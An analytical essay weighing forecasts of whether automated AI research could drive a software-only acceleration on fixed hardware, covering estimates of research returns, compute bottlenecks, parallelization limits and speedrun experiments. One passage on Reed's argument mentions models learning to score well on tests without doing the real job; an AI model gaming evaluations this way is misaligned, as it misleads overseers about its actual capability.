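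### Could efficiency alone be enough?

Converting capability into copies is speculative, so Davidson and Houlden also estimate r for efficiency gains alone. They start from 1.4 again and lower it to about 1 because a gain in training efficiency can bring a smaller gain in runtime efficiency. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for other ways of running models with less compute. These include distillation, sending easy questions to smaller models, removing parameters from a trained model, storing its numbers less precisely, and reusing earlier calculations. They conclude that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 without any capability gains, which they consider broadly consistent with their main estimate of 1.2.

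The two estimates aren't comparable, so they don't show that capability is almost irrelevant. The efficiency-only figure leaves out the three downward corrections for experiments, hardware scale and worsening returns, so it should be compared with the 4 in the main calculation, not the 1.2. Davidson and Houlden offer it as a check on the conversion into copies, which may be why they leave out the corrections, but they don't explain why the corrections shouldn't apply.

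There is a fair argument for leaving out part of the correction for experiments. As a fixed capability requires less compute, researchers can test ideas on smaller models, so the same chips support more experiments. Researchers trying to make existing models more efficient also don't need larger computers to make their work worthwhile.

The correction for hardware scale is harder to avoid. The starting figure of 1.4 is based on the 9-month rate, but an efficiency-only estimate should use the 16-month rate, which holds performance fixed. The correction for worsening returns should probably be larger than in the main calculation, because costs probably have less room to fall than capability has to rise.

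With all three corrections, the efficiency-only r falls to between 0.3 and 0.6. Without the correction for experiments, it is between 0.4 and 0.8.

A direct measurement of runtime efficiency is somewhat more favourable. Forethought reports that, according to OpenAI, the compute needed to run an image classifier of fixed accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, or by half every 15 months. Training efficiency improved at almost the same rate, so the initial cut from 1.4 to 1 may be unnecessary. Starting from the 15-month figure and allowing for post-training and worsening returns gives an r between 0.6 and 1.2, before any correction for experiments. Efficiency gains alone could therefore drive an acceleration, but only if r is near the upper end of that range. Most of the case for an r above 1 depends on AI researchers also becoming smarter.

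### Other ways to make the conversion

Another forecaster estimated how much research labour an algorithmic improvement supplies, at first counting only cheaper and faster copies. The forecaster assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency makes a given capability about 2.4 times cheaper to run (an exponent of 1.25). Smaller models also produce text faster, by roughly the cube root of the saving. The saving is raised to the power of 0.7 because extra copies have to work in parallel, and the speed gain is raised to the power of 0.3. The overall exponent is 1.25 × (0.7 + 0.3/3) = 1, so doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles research labour.

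The forecaster called the round number a coincidence and was unsure about the first step, where exponents from 0.5 to 2 seemed plausible. That range would put the final exponent between 0.4 and 1.6. Allowing for some investment in capability raised the central figure only to 1.1. Davidson replied that this greatly undervalued capability, and the forecaster moved towards an exponent of 2. By the end of the exchange, the forecaster's probability that a software-only acceleration is feasible had risen from about 50% to about 60%.

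Part of the disagreement was about units. The forecaster measured labour by how fast a fixed team works, while Davidson measured it by the number of copies. If labour scales with the number of copies to the power of 0.7, doubling a team's speed is equivalent to having about 2.7 times as many copies. The original exponent of 1 becomes about 1.4 in Davidson's units, so the gap was smaller than it looked.

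Davidson's earlier figures show how much capability gains can change a forecast. Three estimates based only on efficiency put r at about 1, 1.5 and 1.6, and Davidson put the probability of at least a temporary acceleration at 50%. Including capability gains raised the initial r to about 3, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 6, and the probability to about 85%. Other considerations then lowered the probability to 65%. *The AI explosion might never happen* quotes the 65% figure and Davidson's guess that the acceleration would last for two or three orders of magnitude.

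Davidson and Houlden's later central estimate of r is less than half of that 3, although they still double it for capability. They still treat smarter AI as making acceleration more likely, but that effect now has to outweigh much larger corrections for fixed hardware and worsening returns.

### What the data on r measure

The factor of 2 is disputed, and the starting figure itself rests on poor data. To estimate r, researchers need to know how fast research effort grew and how fast software improved as a result. For image recognition, Epoch measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. This method counts a student's first paper the same as a major laboratory's best work, and the average quality of researchers may have changed as the field grew.

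Critics of these estimates also point out that ideas move between fields. Transformers use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and drew heavily on work in computer vision. A count of language researchers leaves out the people who developed them. A count of staff at AI companies leaves out universities, whose research those companies use. Universities have probably grown more slowly than AI companies, so including them would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r. But nobody knows which outside papers to include, since most vision research doesn't help language models.

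Estimates of the rate of software progress are also uncertain, and published figures differ by much more than a factor of two. Estimates for language models usually assume steady progress, but reasoning models may have broken that pattern. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the debate over whether automated research would greatly speed up AI depends enormously on software progress.

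A further criticism is that economists designed this kind of equation for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year, but forecasters now apply it to a research workforce that could grow a thousandfold within months. The equation also treats more researchers and smarter researchers as interchangeable. Yet even an unlimited number of copies of GPT-2 would arguably contribute very little, so no number of them would be equivalent to a smarter model.

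### One company, opposite answers

The data do little to settle whether r is above or below 1. Two calculations use OpenAI's growth since late 2022 or early 2023, and both put the growth in staff at about 2.3-fold a year and in research computing at about 3.7-fold. Yet one gives an r well below 1 and the other an r well above it.

The first calculation assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. It attributes two-thirds of research progress to computing power, because that is roughly computing power's share of OpenAI's research spending. The ratio of software improvement to growth in the combined inputs is then just under 1. In a software-only acceleration, only labour would grow, so multiplying this ratio by labour's one-third share gives an r of about 0.3.

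The second calculation, from 2026, assumes that algorithms improve tenfold a year. The ratio is then 2.8 if all the credit goes to labour and 1.8 if it all goes to computing power. The forecaster who made the calculation took these figures as a naive case for acceleration, but warned that a shortage of computing power could overturn the conclusion. The warning matters because neither ratio allows for computing power staying fixed. If computing power deserved all the credit, as the 1.8 figure assumes, extra researchers would contribute nothing, so the relevant r would be zero.

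If we treat the second calculation in the same way as the first, most of the disagreement comes down to two assumptions:

| Annual improvement in algorithms | Labour's share of the credit | r for training efficiency | r with a factor of 2 for capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | One-third | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3× | One-half | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10× | One-third | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 10× | One-half | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Counting capability raises r from below the threshold of 1 to above it in the third row, and to almost exactly 1 in the second. Whether or not capability is counted, r is below 1 in the first row and above 1 in the last.

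None of these figures accounts for hardware scale or worsening returns. Davidson and Houlden's two corrections for these would together cut the figures by about 60%, bringing even the highest down to about 0.85. The corrections might not apply in full, since the one for hardware scale comes from image recognition. But the tenfold rate probably needs some correction, because it comes from years when training runs kept growing.

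Researchers could measure the capability factor more directly by giving an older and a newer model the same open research problem and the same computing power for experiments, then running more copies of the older model until it made progress as fast as the newer one. Suppose the newer model had ten times the effective compute. If the older model kept up when its copies used five times as much compute to run, the factor would be about 1.2 and Davidson and Houlden's r would be about 0.7. If it needed 50 times as much, the factor would be about 2.2 and r about 1.3. If no number of copies could keep up, the newer model would have a capability that can't be expressed as a number of copies, and the model used to calculate r couldn't account for it.

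## Would new capabilities still arrive if computing power stopped growing?

For smarter automated researchers to drive a software-only acceleration, AI systems must keep getting smarter on a fixed stock of chips. Some forecasters doubt that they would. On this view, new capabilities have mostly come from innovations that help at large scale, and developers needed ever more compute to find or benefit from them. With hardware fixed, better software would mostly make existing capabilities cheaper.

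This argument assumes that innovations need compute to keep growing, but much of the evidence for it shows only that they need a lot of compute. A developer that already trains with 10^26 FLOP can use an innovation that works only above 10^24. Fixed hardware becomes a problem if the next useful innovation needs more than 10^26 FLOP, or if past innovations have delivered their gains gradually as compute budgets grew.

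### Innovations that pay off at scale

Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute. Josephson belongs to the University of Chicago group that wrote *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a review of innovations in several families of language models. The group counted an innovation as compute-dependent if it worked well at scale but gave small models little benefit or even harmed them.

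Sanderson and colleagues estimated the gains mainly from published results:

| Innovation | What it does | Gain in training efficiency | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Keeps all earlier words available | 20–50× | Dependent |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only a few sub-networks for each word | 7–11× | Dependent |
| Sparse attention | Looks back at only some of the earlier words | 4.8–7× | Dependent |
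| Multi-query attention | Stores less information about earlier words | About 1× (but up to 12× faster at producing text) | Dependent |
| Rotary embeddings | Record word order in a new way | 1.7× | Independent |
| Layer normalization | Rescales the numbers inside the network | 1.67× | Independent |
| FlashAttention | Moves less data around the chip | 1× (but 2–4× faster) | Independent |

Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the total gain to compute-dependent innovations. That figure seems to come from comparing the multipliers directly, and on a logarithmic scale the share is about 85%. Josephson acknowledges that nearly all of these innovations are the transformer or modifications of it, so the pattern may reflect one unusual invention.

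The group's own experiments provide only weak support. They added some of these innovations to models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. From the smaller model to the larger one, the multiplier rose from 0.52 to 0.96 for sparse attention and from 0.67 to 0.93 for multi-query attention. By these figures, neither beat the ordinary transformer at either size. However, both had a lower prediction error than the ordinary transformer in the larger model, which should give a multiplier of at least 1 by the paper's definition, so some of the figures must be wrong. The three compute-independent innovations together gave 3.5× in the smaller model but only 1.8× in the larger one. If that decline continued, they would help very little in a frontier model.

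The classification concerns the scale of computing at which an innovation yields gains, which may differ from the scale at which researchers find it. Sanderson and colleagues say that researchers may often identify compute-dependent innovations in small experiments first. For example, the two versions of the transformer in the original 2017 paper took about 3 × 10^18 and 2 × 10^19 FLOP to train. A laboratory with 10^26 FLOP could repeat the larger run about four million times.

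Some ideas do need to be tested on large models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas work only on large models. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), one researcher pointed out that training on human feedback might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. A laboratory without access to large models might have discarded it. But if computing power stopped growing today, laboratories would still have large models to test ideas on.

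Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may use dozens or hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more than most outside researchers can get. Such experiments are probably enough to identify promising compute-dependent ideas without constant frontier-sized runs. Josephson's reply is a good defence of the view that compute matters, but it weakens the case that compute must grow, because a laboratory would keep those chips even if its computing power stopped growing.

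### What DeepSeek-V3 shows about restricted hardware

Josephson's main real-world case is DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company trained under US export controls. Its final training run took 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on the more powerful H100 and performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek's methods included mixture of experts, a compressed form of attention and less precise arithmetic. Josephson notes that the most important of these methods work best at scale.

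So a developer with restricted hardware could still use compute-dependent innovations. However, matching Llama 3.1-405B with an eleventh of the chip time is an efficiency gain, and it looks larger because that model was widely considered inefficient. DeepSeek's hardware was restricted but not fixed, and its chief executive said that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. The case is better evidence that other developers can catch up with limited hardware than that the frontier would keep advancing with it.

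### Computing power for experiments

Fixed compute could hold back progress by limiting the experiments researchers can run. How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If it can, researchers and compute are what economists call substitutes, and more researchers could make up for fixed compute by designing better experiments or ruling out bad ideas in advance. If it can't, the two are complements, and extra researchers would help little without more compute, just as extra cooks help little in a restaurant with one oven.

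The elasticity of substitution measures how much firms shift between compute and researchers when their relative prices change. If compute became half as expensive relative to wages, a firm would use four times as much compute per researcher at an elasticity of 2, and the same amount as before at an elasticity of 0. The inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Davidson and Houlden's forecasting model sets it at 1, so extra researchers always help, but with diminishing returns.

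Below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on the speed of research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much faster than today software could improve with unlimited AI researchers, if compute and labour have equal weight:

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.67 | 4× |
| 0.83 | 32× |
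| 0.91 | About 1,000× |
| 1 | No maximum |

A common estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. If the same figure applied to AI research, it would limit progress to about six times today's speed. In the Forethought note, Davidson considers a limit below 10× implausible and thinks the elasticity for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This is mainly a judgement about what unlimited researchers could do, such as stopping failed experiments early and optimising every part of the training process. Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, but that doesn't mean the limit for AI is high.

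Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They compared each firm's compute per employee with the relative prices of compute and labour, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

With raw compute as the input, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. Replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a firm could run near the size of its largest models changed the elasticity to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By that estimate, extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more of these experiments.

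The estimates disagree because, relative to wages, the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. As compute became much cheaper, firms spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as one would expect if they were using it in place of labour. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than chip prices fell. If firms spent a growing share on these experiments even as the price rose, they presumably couldn't replace them with labour.

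The data are too poor to decide between these readings. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every firm in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. Once the regression holds training compute constant, research compute is constant too, and only headcount can vary. The estimate near zero is therefore weak evidence that laboratories can't replace experiments with thinking. The estimate of 2.58 is also questionable, because adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed it if raw compute were the right input.

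The choice changes what sustained acceleration would require. Whitfill and Wu show that with an elasticity above 1, progress can keep speeding up if the returns to research are high enough. Below 1, it can do so only if improvements become easier to find as software gets better. But if improvements became easier to find, even a fixed staff of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

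Forethought interviewed only five researchers, who mostly expected compute for experiments to be the main constraint. They imagined a company with 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, and guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. With equal weights on labour and compute, that range fits any elasticity of substitution between them from about 0.5 to 0.93, so it hardly narrows the estimate. The scenario also had compute growing at its usual rate, so their guesses for fixed hardware would presumably have been lower.

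### Do cheaper experiments help with new capabilities?

Forethought's most important reply to the compute objection is that better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments with the same computing power. This reply is strong for research on achieving existing capabilities with less compute, but weaker for research on new ones, because a better algorithm also raises the capability of the largest model the laboratory can train. Whitfill and Wu point out that the number of experiments the laboratory can run near that new frontier stays the same. A laboratory that can run three frontier-sized experiments a year before the improvement can still run only three afterwards, though each will produce a better model.

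Forethought responds that experiments near the frontier can't be essential. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. Yet algorithmic progress doesn't appear to have slowed. This is good evidence that researchers can learn from experiments well below the frontier. With fixed hardware, the number of possible frontier-sized experiments would at least stop falling. But ordinary experiments kept getting larger during that decade, so nobody has observed what happens to progress when they stop growing.

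### Computing power for the final training run

Even researchers who could discover everything in tiny experiments would still need to train the final model. Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's essay on software progress that existing models of software-only acceleration leave out this constraint. They include research labour, and sometimes compute for experiments, but don't treat the growth of training runs as a source of software progress. (Davidson and Houlden's correction for hardware scale is a partial exception.)

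Gundlach and colleagues traced most measured algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Those benefits would stop growing if training compute did. Suppose an innovation's efficiency gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the gain rises about 1.5-fold a year without any new ideas. If total measured progress is threefold a year, new ideas contribute the remaining factor of 2, so progress would slow to twofold a year if compute stopped growing.

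The NanoGPT speedrun gives some idea of progress at a fixed scale. In this public contest, entrants train a small model based on nanoGPT to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach treats the contest's gains as covering progress in this kind of training from 2019 to 2026, or about 1.6× a year with model size and data fixed. At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes about ten years. Gundlach found no innovation in the contest that clearly depended strongly on scale. The gains were slightly larger in small models, and the contest's founder has said that some of the tricks probably won't work in bigger ones.

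Training time is another limit. If a frontier run takes 90 days, a developer that wants ten new generations a year has to finish each one in about five weeks, with roughly 40% of the compute. The first 2.5-fold gain in efficiency would then only make up for the lost compute, without making the model more capable.

If computing power stopped growing, a developer could still put more of its chips into one training run, but if it already uses a quarter of them, this gives at most a one-time fourfold increase in training compute. Researchers might also find many small improvements that work at any scale, or a method that uses today's compute much better than the transformer does. Ho suspects this is hard, since otherwise someone would probably have done it already. That inference is reasonable for today's researchers, but less so for a workforce a thousand times larger. The transformer also took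 very little compute to discover.

Ho and Davidson disagree less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Ho leans against a software-only acceleration because of compute constraints, but gives perhaps a 15% chance of something like five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of at least that much without more hardware.

### New capabilities from better data

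Better data may avoid much of the constraint on training runs. Ho suggests that AI systems might accelerate their own progress just by building better training environments, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. If Millidge is right that most progress comes from data, better environments could matter more than any new architecture. Reasoning training has already added abilities using a small fraction of the compute used to train the original models.

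Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this route is slow because developers now add capabilities one at a time, whereas larger models used to bring many at once. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that sells training environments and describes each one as a week of an engineer's work to correct a single failure in a frontier model.

Automated engineers could build environments much faster, so building them is not a lasting obstacle where a computer can check the result. Reed's stronger point is that the necessary data doesn't exist for most jobs. The internet contains plenty of advice about negotiating or running a company, but few records of every step someone took and what each step led to. A more efficient learner can't make up for data that nobody has collected. Reed thinks AI systems would have to collect this data by working in the real economy, since only customers and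 competitors can show whether an attempt succeeded.

Simulated practice can also teach a model to score well without doing the job. Reed notes that on a well-known software test, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading. An isolated group of AI researchers might therefore record rapid progress while their models improved much less at real work.

Reed overstates the difficulty for AI research. Much of that work consists of writing code and running experiments, so a laboratory can generate its own problems and see some of the results within hours. Reed's argument fits medicine, business and war much better, and it concerns how fast AI could surpass people in every field. It doesn't imply that new capabilities would stop arriving if computing power stopped growing. If anything, new capabilities would depend more on labour and data than on larger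 training runs in a world where engineers add abilities one environment at a time.

### A million researchers at once

Even with enough compute and data, a larger research workforce may not be able to divide up the work. Davidson and Houlden's model includes diminishing returns to extra researchers but no upper limit on how much they could speed up progress.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that more researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time and then combine the results. Duplicating a factory doubles its output, but duplicating a research team adds nothing if both teams make the same discovery. In Trammell's example, a robot factory that could hire any number of engineers still couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because the engineers would have to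 find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

AI research has similar limits. Each step of a training run depends on the one before, so extra chips can run more experiments side by side but can't always finish one sooner. AI researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one model can share code and memories more easily than people can, which might bring a large initial gain. But Trammell expects some maximum at any given time.

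Better tools for dividing and coordinating work can raise that maximum. Trammell calls these parallelization technology and considers how fast they might improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual forecasts still hold.
- If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress still accelerates without limit, but takes longer to do so.
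- If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may make progress faster, but it won't keep accelerating.

Nobody has measured which is most realistic. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, models performance as rising with the logarithms of the number of parallel workers and the time they have. Under that formula, a hundred times more compute is best used to run ten times as many workers for ten times as long. Much of the extra compute would therefore go into longer projects instead of faster ones.

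Smarter researchers don't face this limit in the same way. Suppose a team needs ten rounds of experiments to find a good method, because each result suggests what to try next. A thousand extra copies of an AI model can't skip to the tenth round, but a researcher with better judgement might need only three. Trammell also expects AI systems to become more varied. Copies of a model now tend to share the same blind spots, so a hundred of them may be less useful than two researchers who think differently.

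If these limits are tight, efficiency gains that only make it possible to run more copies of an AI soon stop helping, and an acceleration depends even more on new capabilities. Smarter researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish, but they may find training methods that need fewer steps.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about bottlenecks in general. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough. But higher output in their model also pays for more research, so the result doesn't show what software could achieve on fixed hardware.

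### Experiments on fixed hardware

Experiments could replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Ho proposes testing how a compute shortage affects software progress. One way would be to randomly assign different compute budgets to similar teams, compare what they discover, and then test the discoveries in much larger models to see which still work. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time. This would show when extra agents begin to duplicate work, and how many more could contribute if they had better coordination tools.

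The speedrun's history shows that training can get much faster on fixed hardware. METR (2026) reports that 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, a 31-fold speedup. They also invented Muon, a method of updating a model's parameters that developers later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. So at least one discovery made on small, fixed hardware was useful near the frontier.

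But the contestants could draw on ideas from the rest of the field. Directly imported ideas contributed 6.7×, adapted ideas 3×, and the contestants' own inventions 1.6×. If all research had been limited to eight chips, they might have had far fewer ideas to import.

AI agents have begun to contribute as well. METR found four records credited jointly to a person and an AI agent. Their ideas were all fairly shallow, though recent human contributions were not clearly deeper. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* reported that two agents had made about 10,000 training runs in a version of the contest that counts training steps. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 needed by the best human method. For its post *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company then ran 153 trials with 18 models, each trial on eight chips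 for up to eight days. The best trial used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and needed 2,726 steps, according to Plushcap's identically titled summary of the post.

Not all the results favour the agents. *MLS-Bench* (2026) let five of them divide a limited compute budget among experiments of different sizes before testing a final method for training language models. They had more choices than under the standard procedure, which allowed three full-sized runs, but they generally performed worse. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 used much of its budget and did worse. Those agents evidently couldn't use judgement to make up for scarce compute, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released considerably stronger models, so the experiment is worth repeating.

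Results from small models may not carry over to the frontier. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built an agent to improve a training program of just 630 lines (Fortune, 2026). He expects the leading laboratories to do the same, but says it is "a lot more complex at scale." At that scale, discoveries by Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve cut the time to train a language model by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu. METR (2026) warned in July that people mostly report successes, which makes it hard to judge how much such agents contribute overall.

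Speedrun contestants all try to reach the same score in less time or fewer steps, so their results can't show whether new capabilities would arrive on fixed hardware. A better test would fix the training budget and reward the most capable model. The organisers could include tasks that the starting model fails even after thousands of attempts, and keep some of them secret so that contestants couldn't train for them. If the contestants' models solved more of those tasks each year, growing compute would not be necessary for new capabilities, at least at that scale. If the models only got better at tasks the starting model could already do, the case that new capabilities depend on growing compute would be much stronger. Repeating the contest with 100 times the budget would show whether the answer depends on scale.
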